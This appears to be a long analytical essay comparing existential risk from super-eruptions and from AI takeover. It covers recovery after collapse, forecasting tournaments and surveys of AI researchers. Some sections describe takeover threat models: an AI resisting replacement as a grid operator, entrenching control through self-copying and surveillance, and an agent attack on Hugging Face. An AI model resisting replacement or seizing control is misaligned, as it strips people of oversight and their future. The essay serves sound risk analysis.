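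Resources are also central to the case against recovery. Industrial countries have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach, and a second industrial revolution might have to happen without it. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is unclear whether charcoal could replace coal. Metals are a smaller problem, since survivors could melt down scrap from the ruins instead of mining and refining ore.

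The post's other main argument, which draws on essays by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, is that the population might never recover, because the rapid growth of recent centuries was not inevitable. Fewer people would also mean fewer inventors. The post adds that another scientific revolution might never happen, and that little research has gone into archives that a culture with a different language could understand.

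The population argument is less convincing for a collapsed society than for a rich one. Birth rates have fallen in countries with cities, schools and contraception, and a collapse would take much of that away. Farming societies usually grew until they ran short of land. A recovering population could still stop growing well below today's level, so this history doesn't show that industry would return. The possible loss of cheap energy is the stronger objection.

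A slow recovery would not in itself be very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that the risk of natural extinction is at most 1 in 87,000 per year, which gives humanity at most a 6% chance of dying out in 5,000 years. A failed recovery is therefore more likely to mean lasting poverty than extinction.

Willis and colleagues have high confidence that extinction is permanent. They have medium confidence in their understanding of recovery from lesser catastrophes, for which there is some historical evidence, and low confidence in their understanding of recovery from a collapse of civilisation. They stress that low confidence means new evidence could easily change the assessment, not that the probability is low.

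Baum likewise calls the relative harm of collapse and extinction a major uncertainty that researchers have analyzed little. He reports that Bostrom and Ord briefly argue that survivors would very probably recover, while a more detailed 2019 analysis he wrote with colleagues is less optimistic.

This uncertainty affects the volcanic risk. If one super-eruption in ten caused a global collapse and one collapse in ten were permanent, the existential risk would be 0.67% × 10% × 10%, or about 1 in 15,000 per century, which is close to Ord's estimate. If half of collapses were permanent, the risk would be about 1 in 3,000.

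### Another super-eruption during the recovery

A further worry is that another super-eruption could strike before a tiny population had recovered. At one every 15,000 years, the chance of at least one in *t* years is:

*chance of another eruption = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 15,000)*

This gives a 28% chance of a super-eruption during a recovery lasting 5,000 years and a 43% chance during one lasting 8,500. Faster population growth would shorten the dangerous period. A population of 8,000 that grew by 0.5% a year would reach eight million in about 1,400 years, with a 9% chance of a super-eruption in that time. At 0.04% a year, closer to the average for early farming societies, it would take about 17,000 years, with a 68% chance.

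Rodriguez leaves second catastrophes out of her estimates, so the true risk is somewhat higher than hers. But a second catastrophe is a serious danger only if the first leaves a few thousand people, and a super-eruption would almost certainly leave many millions. The worry applies more after an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Even then, a super-eruption might not kill all the survivors, since early humans lived through about 20 of them with much simpler tools.

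### What would make an AI failure reversible

Losses of control to AI range from incidents that people can end in a day to outcomes that nobody could undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a failure becomes an existential catastrophe only if the harm spreads, attempts to intervene fail, and humanity loses any realistic way to recover. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the others.

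The mildest outcome is a contained failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could end the attack because its staff eventually noticed it, still controlled the computers the agents ran on, and didn't need the agents to keep the company running. Willis and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to modify AI systems or roll them back to an earlier version. Either measure works only if no copy is running elsewhere, and neither can retrieve stolen data.

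A partial loss of control would be harder to reverse. Suppose an AI system ran a country's power grid and resisted attempts to replace it. Engineers could disconnect it if the grid had manual controls that enough of them still knew how to use. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly think that handing decisions to AI stays reversible while people keep real decision-making rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. All of these cost money, so a company or government under pressure from competitors might let them lapse.

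In the worst case, regaining control could mean shutting down most of the world's computers. Deliveries, payments and hospitals would stop, and many people could die. But civilisation could probably recover, so a shutdown could be worth it to prevent a permanent takeover. The decision would be very hard to make in time, because the harm would be certain and immediate while people might still disagree about the danger.

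Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the institutions that prevent a disaster may be the ones needed for recovery. After an eruption, governments and armies could distribute food. An AI system that had taken over would already control those institutions or have made them powerless.

Disempowerment after an AI takeover could be lasting. Human dictatorships have ended because rulers died, their supporters changed sides or other countries defeated them. An AI system doesn't age, and it can copy itself. If it had robots to do its work, it wouldn't need human supporters, and after a worldwide takeover no free country would be left to intervene. It could also watch for resistance everywhere at once.

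People might still regain control if the system broke down, if rival AI systems fought each other, or if the system chose to hand power back. Suppose they had a constant chance *g* of regaining control each year and a chance *d* of dying out first. Then:

*chance of ever regaining control = g ÷ (g + d)*

If *g* were 0.1% and *d* were 0.3%, humanity would have a one in four chance of recovering its future, and the average wait until either recovery or extinction would be 250 years. If there were no risk of extinction, even a tiny constant *g* would make eventual recovery certain. A takeover is therefore permanent only if *g* falls towards zero quickly enough, or if humanity dies out before it recovers.

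An AI takeover could well end. No one has built a machine that kept the same goals for a thousand years, and a system that kept modifying itself might change in ways it didn't intend. This is a fair reason to doubt that every takeover would last forever. But an AI system whose goals had changed might still have no interest in giving up power. It would also probably learn from every failed rebellion, and after a few generations nobody would remember how to run a society without it.

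Humans could not recover from extinction, whatever its cause. An AI system that hunted survivors would make extinction more likely, because the dangers facing the scattered groups in Rodriguez's calculation would no longer be independent of one another.

The RAND study contains almost nothing on recovery from an AI catastrophe. In its table of ways to reduce each risk, Willis and colleagues list stockpiles of food and medical supplies under response and recovery for nuclear war, and better observation and warnings for supervolcanoes. For AI, they write "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Recovery could still be possible, even if it is hard to plan for. The entry is also too pessimistic for milder outcomes, since governments could prepare for a partial loss of control by keeping manual controls and training people to use them. It is easier to defend for a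 completed takeover, because any recovery plan would have to work against an AI that could probably read it.

### Whether another intelligent species might evolve

If an eruption killed every human, other animals would survive, and a species descended from them might eventually build a civilisation. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so by his definition such a species could make the loss less than total.

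There would be plenty of time for recovery, since Baum estimates that the Earth has roughly another billion years before the sun makes it too hot for life. That is about 15 times as long as mammals have had since most dinosaurs died out. Chimpanzees, crows and octopuses already solve problems and use tools. New coal could also form during those billion years.

The main reason to doubt that another technological species would evolve is that only one has, as far as anyone knows. Willis and colleagues mention that an earlier civilisation could have vanished without leaving evidence, but nothing suggests that one did. If technological species appear at random at a rate of one per 3.5 billion years, roughly the time life has existed, the chance of another in the next billion years is about 25%. If the rate is one per 600 million years, roughly the time animals have existed, the chance is about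 80%.

Both figures could be much too high because of a bias like the anthropic shadow: anyone able to do the calculation will find at least one success, however rare successes are. A disaster that killed every human would probably also kill the other great apes, so evolution would have to start from more distant relatives.

Even the higher figure, an 80% chance of a successor as valuable as humanity, would hardly affect the comparison with AI. It would cut the expected loss from a volcanic extinction to a fifth, but extinction is already by far the least likely result of an eruption. And for anyone who cares about humanity in particular, another species' success wouldn't make up for the loss at all.

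### Whether a world run by AI could have value

After an AI takeover, humanity's successors would already exist. If AI systems could be happy, form friendships and make discoveries, a future full of them might be worth a great deal, even without people. Baum says much research on global catastrophe rests on a moral view that adds up well-being across all of space and time. On that view, a happy machine would count as much as an equally happy human. Carlsmith gives a 5% chance that a permanent loss of human power would not be an existential catastrophe, which leaves some room for such a future.

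Willis and colleagues describe a related dispute about what it would mean for humanity to continue. Some people think humanity would continue through beings who descended from humans in some way, such as minds uploaded to computers. Others think this would require living bodies, the freedom to act or a recognisably human culture. AI systems are a harder case than uploaded minds, because they learned from human writing but were never human.

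Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, which is the first problem with the hopeful view. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared an advanced economy with no conscious beings to a Disneyland without children. Even conscious systems might suffer, or spend their existence on something worthless. A takeover by misaligned AI would be an especially bad way to choose successors, since the AI's goals would result from a training error.

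Another objection, which doesn't depend on what the machines are like, is that people alive now would lose their lives or their freedom without having agreed to it. On most moral views that emphasise rights, this would be a terrible wrong, even if the beings that replaced those people led wonderful lives.

The possibility of valuable successors reduces the expected loss from an AI takeover, but probably not by enough to reverse the ranking. On Ord's figures, the existential risk from AI is a thousand times that from super-eruptions. To reverse the ranking, a person would have to expect a world run by AI to keep more than about 99.9% of the value of humanity's future. Someone who gave that world an even chance of being just as good would only halve the expected loss.

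## Forecasts and assessments that rank both threats

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI is a thousand times his estimate for super-eruptions, but both are one philosopher's judgement. Few other people have estimated both risks, and their estimates differ in the outcomes and periods they cover and the methods they use. Many more people have estimated the risk from AI alone.

### Estimates of both risks

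In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk for the hundred years to 2120 at one in six, with AI accounting for more than half of it. He put the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000. He warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the volcanic one three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 110 times as large.

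*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. For the next hundred years, it put the chance at 0.00003% for a super-eruption, or about one in three million, and 0–10% for AI. It also estimated the chance of an event big enough to start a chain that could lead to an infinite impact. This was 0.002% for a super-eruption and again 0–10% for AI, because Pamlin and Armstrong thought an AI capable of doing that much harm could probably cause an infinite impact.

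Because the range for AI starts at zero, it doesn't show that AI is a greater risk than any other. Pamlin and Armstrong called AI the risk about which least is known, and noted that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of them AI enthusiasts. They described all their numbers as placeholders. Their volcanic estimates look too low. At the frequency Willis and colleagues use, 0.002% per century would mean that only about one super-eruption in 300 seriously threatened civilisation, which is hard to believe when some climate models predict several years of failed harvests.

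Noy and Uher ranked AI highest of their four risks and also thought it was the hardest to predict. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that ordinary economic methods fail for extreme catastrophes. The expected loss depends on whether probabilities fall faster than damages rise as disasters get worse, and Noy and Uher accept that nobody has enough experience to know.

The table adds the forecasts from a 2022 tournament, which asked about all non-human causes together and not about volcanoes separately.

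| Source | Date | Outcome | Period | AI | Volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0–10% | 0.00003% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Event that could lead to either | 100 years | 0–10% | 0.002% |
| Noy and Uher | 2022 | Global or existential catastrophe | Not fixed | Highest of four risks | Lower |
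| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.0043% (all non-human causes) |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Death of over 10% of people | To 2100 | 2.13% | 0.05% (all non-human causes) |

The first three sources are not independent. Armstrong and Ord both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord for his help, and Noy and Uher draw on Ord's book. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same ranking from three separate groups would be. The tournament is a better check because half of its participants had no professional stake in any of the threats.

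### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The others were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI or nuclear war. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts as they argued with teammates, and each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning as well as for forecasts.

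Forecasters cannot wait until 2100 to be rewarded for accuracy, and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments work badly for this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others' answers most closely scored highest.

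This scoring method rewards people for thinking hard about what a well-informed group would conclude, but not for being right if the group is wrong. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's thinking more than insight.

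The table gives the median forecasts, meaning the middle answer in each group.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from non-human causes (superforecasters) | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Over 10% of people die because of AI (AI experts) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
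| Over 10% of people die because of AI (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die from non-human causes (superforecasters) | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

The superforecasters rated AI about 88 times as likely as all non-human causes to cause extinction by 2100. Ord's ratio of AI to natural risks is 1,000. He put the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, compared with about five times for the superforecasters. Hadshar's statement that they and Ord agree on the ratios between risks is therefore only roughly true.

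For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters reversed the order and rated non-human causes four times as likely as AI. Their figures for non-human causes imply an almost constant hazard rate of about one in two million per year, as expected for volcanoes and asteroids. For AI, subtracting each forecast from the next gives a rough hazard of one in eight million per year up to 2030, one in 67,000 from 2030 to 2050, and one in 14,000 after that. They ranked AI lower in the short run because they thought dangerous AI was unlikely to exist yet. Even so, they thought AI was four times as likely as non-human causes to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

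#### What the non-human category covers

The non-human category covers volcanoes, asteroids and other natural disasters, but not natural diseases. The superforecasters' figure for volcanoes alone therefore cannot be higher than 0.0043%. The chance of a super-eruption between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.5%, so their forecast implies that fewer than one in 100 super-eruptions would cause extinction.

They may have underestimated the risk from volcanoes, since most of them had probably thought much less about eruptions than about AI. But correcting even a very large error would not change their ranking. Based on the survival record, a super-eruption has at most about a 14% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying that by the 0.5% chance of a super-eruption by 2100 gives 0.07%, a fifth of their figure for extinction from AI. If every super-eruption killed more than a tenth of humanity, the risk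 of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100 would be 0.5%, compared with their 2.13% for AI.

The questions also left out disempowerment, which is much of what makes AI takeover an existential risk. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers divided existential catastrophe into extinction and a lesser catastrophe. They set the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors, and counted the death of over 10% of people within five years as a catastrophe. Including disempowerment could only raise the AI figure.

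#### How the forecasts depended on AI progress

After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, existed by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now thinks AGI will almost certainly arrive by 2070 should therefore give a figure closer to 1%, which is about 230 times the figure for non-human causes, than to 0.38%.

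The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. These groups had only 16 and five members. Even 0.088% is about 20 times the superforecasters' figure for non-human causes, but it is only slightly above 0.07%, the upper limit for super-eruptions based on the survival record. Anyone who trusts these participants most and also accepts that upper limit as the volcanic risk would have to call the two extinction risks roughly equal.

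Excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument, with incentives to share the best reasons, barely changed either side's views.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

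By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

| Result that AI achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
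| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, so their record on AI doesn't show that they are right about extinction. They expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also more wrong about how cheap clean hydrogen would become. They may have expected more from new technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on climate.

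Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy and their views on long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

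The superforecasters' mistake about AI still weakens their low estimates, which rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. They gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%. AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. The mistake is much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI would seek control or succeed in killing everyone. None of the 38 questions tested that, and none concerned volcanoes.

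### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters expected that agreement slightly sooner than the experts did.

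The panel's short-range forecasts again seem to underestimate AI progress. In April and May, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model with the same success rate on tasks that take 3.1 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May and June forecasts of AI killing more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert's forecast differed between a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

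| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Even the 2% estimate for slow progress is four times the chance that a super-eruption will happen at all by 2100.

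The experts' figures cover every way AI might directly cause mass death, so they don't estimate the risk of takeover itself. People who expected smaller AI disasters most often named cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure. The 10% might include deaths from a war fought with AI weapons under human control, but it would not include a takeover that killed no one.

The highest recent figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential security asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, though AI was clearly the main concern. Some respondents said that most of their estimate was for disempowerment, and one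 put extinction below 10%.

These people know the arguments well, but most of them chose their work because they already thought the risk was high. Asking them about the danger of AI is like asking volcanologists who campaign for better monitoring how much volcanoes matter. Their answers show how well-informed people who are worried about AI see the risk, but they are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

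### What AI researchers think

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. These researchers build AI, and most don't work on its dangers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

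The researchers randomly assigned three versions of the question. One covered AI advances causing this outcome at any time, one covered only the next hundred years, and one covered only cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI. The last is the closest to takeover, and its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the other two. It should have been lower, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% hardly affects a comparison with one in 10,000.

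#### Who answered

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to a survey run by AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the view of people already worried about existential risk. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done any careful analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

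Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the researchers she contacted responded, so people worried about AI could have been more willing to take part. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. People who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%.

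Respondents who had hardly considered the subject gave the same figure as everyone else, which is good evidence against the charge that worried people produced the result. This agreement also makes the figure less informative, because for many of these respondents 5% may have meant little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

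#### Probability and worry

A University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. More than 4,000 AI researchers were asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were more common answers, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, and object to asking for probabilities at all because they think a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

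Both surveys can be right. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% figure measures what people worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is. It also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team member who did most of the sorting notes that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The published list has separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%), all of which could include fears of a takeover. Counting them all would bring the share to about 10% at most.

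The London survey may also be less representative. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4% of those invited. They answered in the summer of 2024, before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, so the findings are older than the 2026 publication date suggests.

#### How the wording changes the answer

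The largest known effect of wording comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A similar drop would put the 5% median from the 2023 survey far below Ord's estimate for super-eruptions.

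Grace doubts that the effect is usually so large. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and people don't choose those numbers when they mean one in a million. The superforecasters also used very small percentages for non-human causes, so the format didn't prevent them from giving small answers for AI. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to compare an AI estimate from one survey with a volcanic estimate from another. Ideally, the same people would estimate both in the same format, as the superforecasters did.

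The definition of a catastrophe can also change the figures greatly. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), "catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hurricane Katrina caused losses above $100 billion without threatening civilisation. Under this definition, 272 experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts. With measures the experts considered practical, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

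### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts to find the sources of their disagreement. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31. The institute reported that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%.

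The table compares these with the other estimates for AI.

| Who | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Worried experts | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI experts on the standing panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% to 10% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% to 10% |
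| Sceptics | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Even the sceptics' figure is 12 times Ord's estimate for super-eruptions, and many of them described their own estimates as worryingly high. Hadshar lists a lower estimate by Fodor, who puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, a twentieth of Ord's volcanic figure. Anyone who accepts both numbers should rank super-eruptions higher. But Ord's is at the high end of volcanic estimates, and Grilo's is far below even Fodor's AI figure.

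The sceptics and the worried experts made similar long-term forecasts and disagreed mostly about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the worried experts gave 40%. But the worried experts' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

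They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried experts pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to many large mammals. No question that would be answered by 2030 was expected to close more than about 5% of the gap between them.

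The sceptics said that seeing AI acquire dangerous abilities and seek power in harmful ways in the real world could change their minds, but they gave little weight to theory alone. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is partly evidence of that kind, though the agents weren't trying to gain lasting power. A sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate well above 0.12% because of it and still be far below 20%.

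## Comparing a measured frequency with a degree of belief

The 0.67% chance of a super-eruption this century comes from counting past eruptions. No AI takeover has happened, so every estimate of that risk, including Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, is a measure of how strongly someone believes it will happen. Some people think this makes the comparison with volcanoes meaningless.

### Whether the probabilities differ in kind

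*An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, contains both sides of this argument. A content writer frightened by predictions of AI doom asked for help thinking about them. One person answered that humans could plausibly go extinct from AI, and also from supervolcanoes.

A reply objected that a low probability means "fundamentally different things" in the two cases. The volcanic probability is frequentist and describes how often eruptions happen, while the AI probability is Bayesian, a credence that describes the state of someone's knowledge. Perhaps some share of technological civilisations do die out because of AI, or perhaps that could never happen and people don't know it yet.

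The reply to this was that the estimates for volcanoes and AI differ only in degree. The chain of causes leading to extinction is shorter for volcanoes, and natural history supports some of its links. But there is no record of super-eruptions wiping out human civilisations, so almost any probability of extinction depends on a model of what would happen.

That answer is correct, because the volcanic risk is the frequency of eruptions multiplied by the chance that an eruption would end humanity's prospects. The frequency depends partly on a fitted curve, and the chance is a degree of belief, so their product is also a degree of belief. The suspicion that the catastrophe may be impossible applies to volcanoes too, since Cassidy thinks an explosive eruption could never cause extinction on its own.

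More data about smaller events would not necessarily help. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Extending that relationship to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next 50 years. But if frequency fell slightly faster with the number of deaths beyond the largest known attacks, the chance could be a thousand times lower. For eruptions, titotal points out that the data provide little evidence about how people would respond.

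Frequencies and credences do differ in how much new evidence should change them. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and nobody has ever tossed another. A fair guess for either is a 50% chance of heads. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, Laplace's rule gives:

*tested coin: (510 + 1) ÷ (1,010 + 2) ≈ 50.5%*

*untested coin: (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 92%*

The eruption rate is like the tested coin, and the chance of an AI takeover is more like the untested one. A year of surprising AI incidents, or of unexpectedly good safety research, could reasonably change someone's estimate of the takeover risk severalfold. But until that evidence arrives, someone betting on a single toss has no reason to prefer either coin.

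### RAND's alternative to a ranking

Willis and colleagues give likelihoods only "where feasible" and do not use them to rank the six threats in their RAND study. One reason is that the evidence is thin, since AI risks are new and super-eruptions are rare and happened long ago. Asking experts would not solve this, because the team would have low confidence in probabilities from any source for such poorly understood risks.

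The other reason is that the threats arise from very different processes. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are rare natural events. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war come from processes people have lived with for decades or centuries, while AI risk comes from a new one. Willis and colleagues think that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

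Their ratings of the evidence are much better for volcanoes than for AI.

| | Supervolcanoes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | One super-eruption in about 15,000 years | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions |
| Quality of evidence | Clear evidence that super-eruptions happen, and an understanding of their regional effects | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
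| Main gaps | When and where one will happen, and its global effects | Both likelihood and consequences |
| Change over the next decade | Unlikely | Too uncertain to measure with any confidence |

The evidence on volcanoes is best for damage near the eruption and weaker for global effects, which matter more for existential risk. The same study's chart of evidence quality lists local and global effects separately.

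Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every threat instead of ranking them: how it could unfold, what harm it could do, how uncertain the answers are, when the harm would come, and what people could do about it. Some researchers call this a storyline approach. It divides a threat into steps, so readers can see which steps scientists understand and where someone could intervene. For example, the team knows of no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, so governments would have to work on warnings, evacuation and food. For AI, most of the measures the team lists come before the harm, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions or a pause in development.

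This is a better basis for a disaster plan than a single number, but it doesn't show which risk is larger. Poor evidence can still be enough to rank the two risks if the gap between them is larger than the likely errors in estimating them, just as a person who has never weighed a lorry or a bicycle can be sure that the lorry is heavier.

### Why choices need a common scale

Bayesians reply that people compare these risks whether or not they write down a number. Suppose a government could spend a billion dollars to cut either risk by a tenth. If preventing a catastrophe is all that matters, spending the money on volcanoes makes sense only if the volcanic risk is at least as large as the AI risk. A minister who chooses between them without estimating either risk is still comparing them, but nobody can check the comparison because the estimates were never stated.

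In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a similar argument from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He points out that engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers surveyed afterwards put the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and when a choice is unavoidable, Price says, "there is no alternative to working with these rough materials". However, the Challenger engineers had designed the part that failed, so they understood it better than anyone understands a future AI system.

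In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept forecasts of AI doom as an academic exercise but not as a reason for laws. They think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the probability it relies on, either from past cases or from a trusted theory. Nothing like an AI takeover has happened, and no such theory exists for AI. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate what impact would darken the sky. Volcanologists can likewise estimate how often large eruptions occur, but the effects remain in doubt because climate models give different results.

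A forecaster's past success doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never answers below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the more accurate forecaster would score higher under a common scoring rule. So no tournament could show whether someone who gives AI doom a 1% chance should have said one in a million. This is a strong objection to trusting a particular figure because a superforecaster gave it, and it applies equally to superforecasters' tiny figures for natural disasters.

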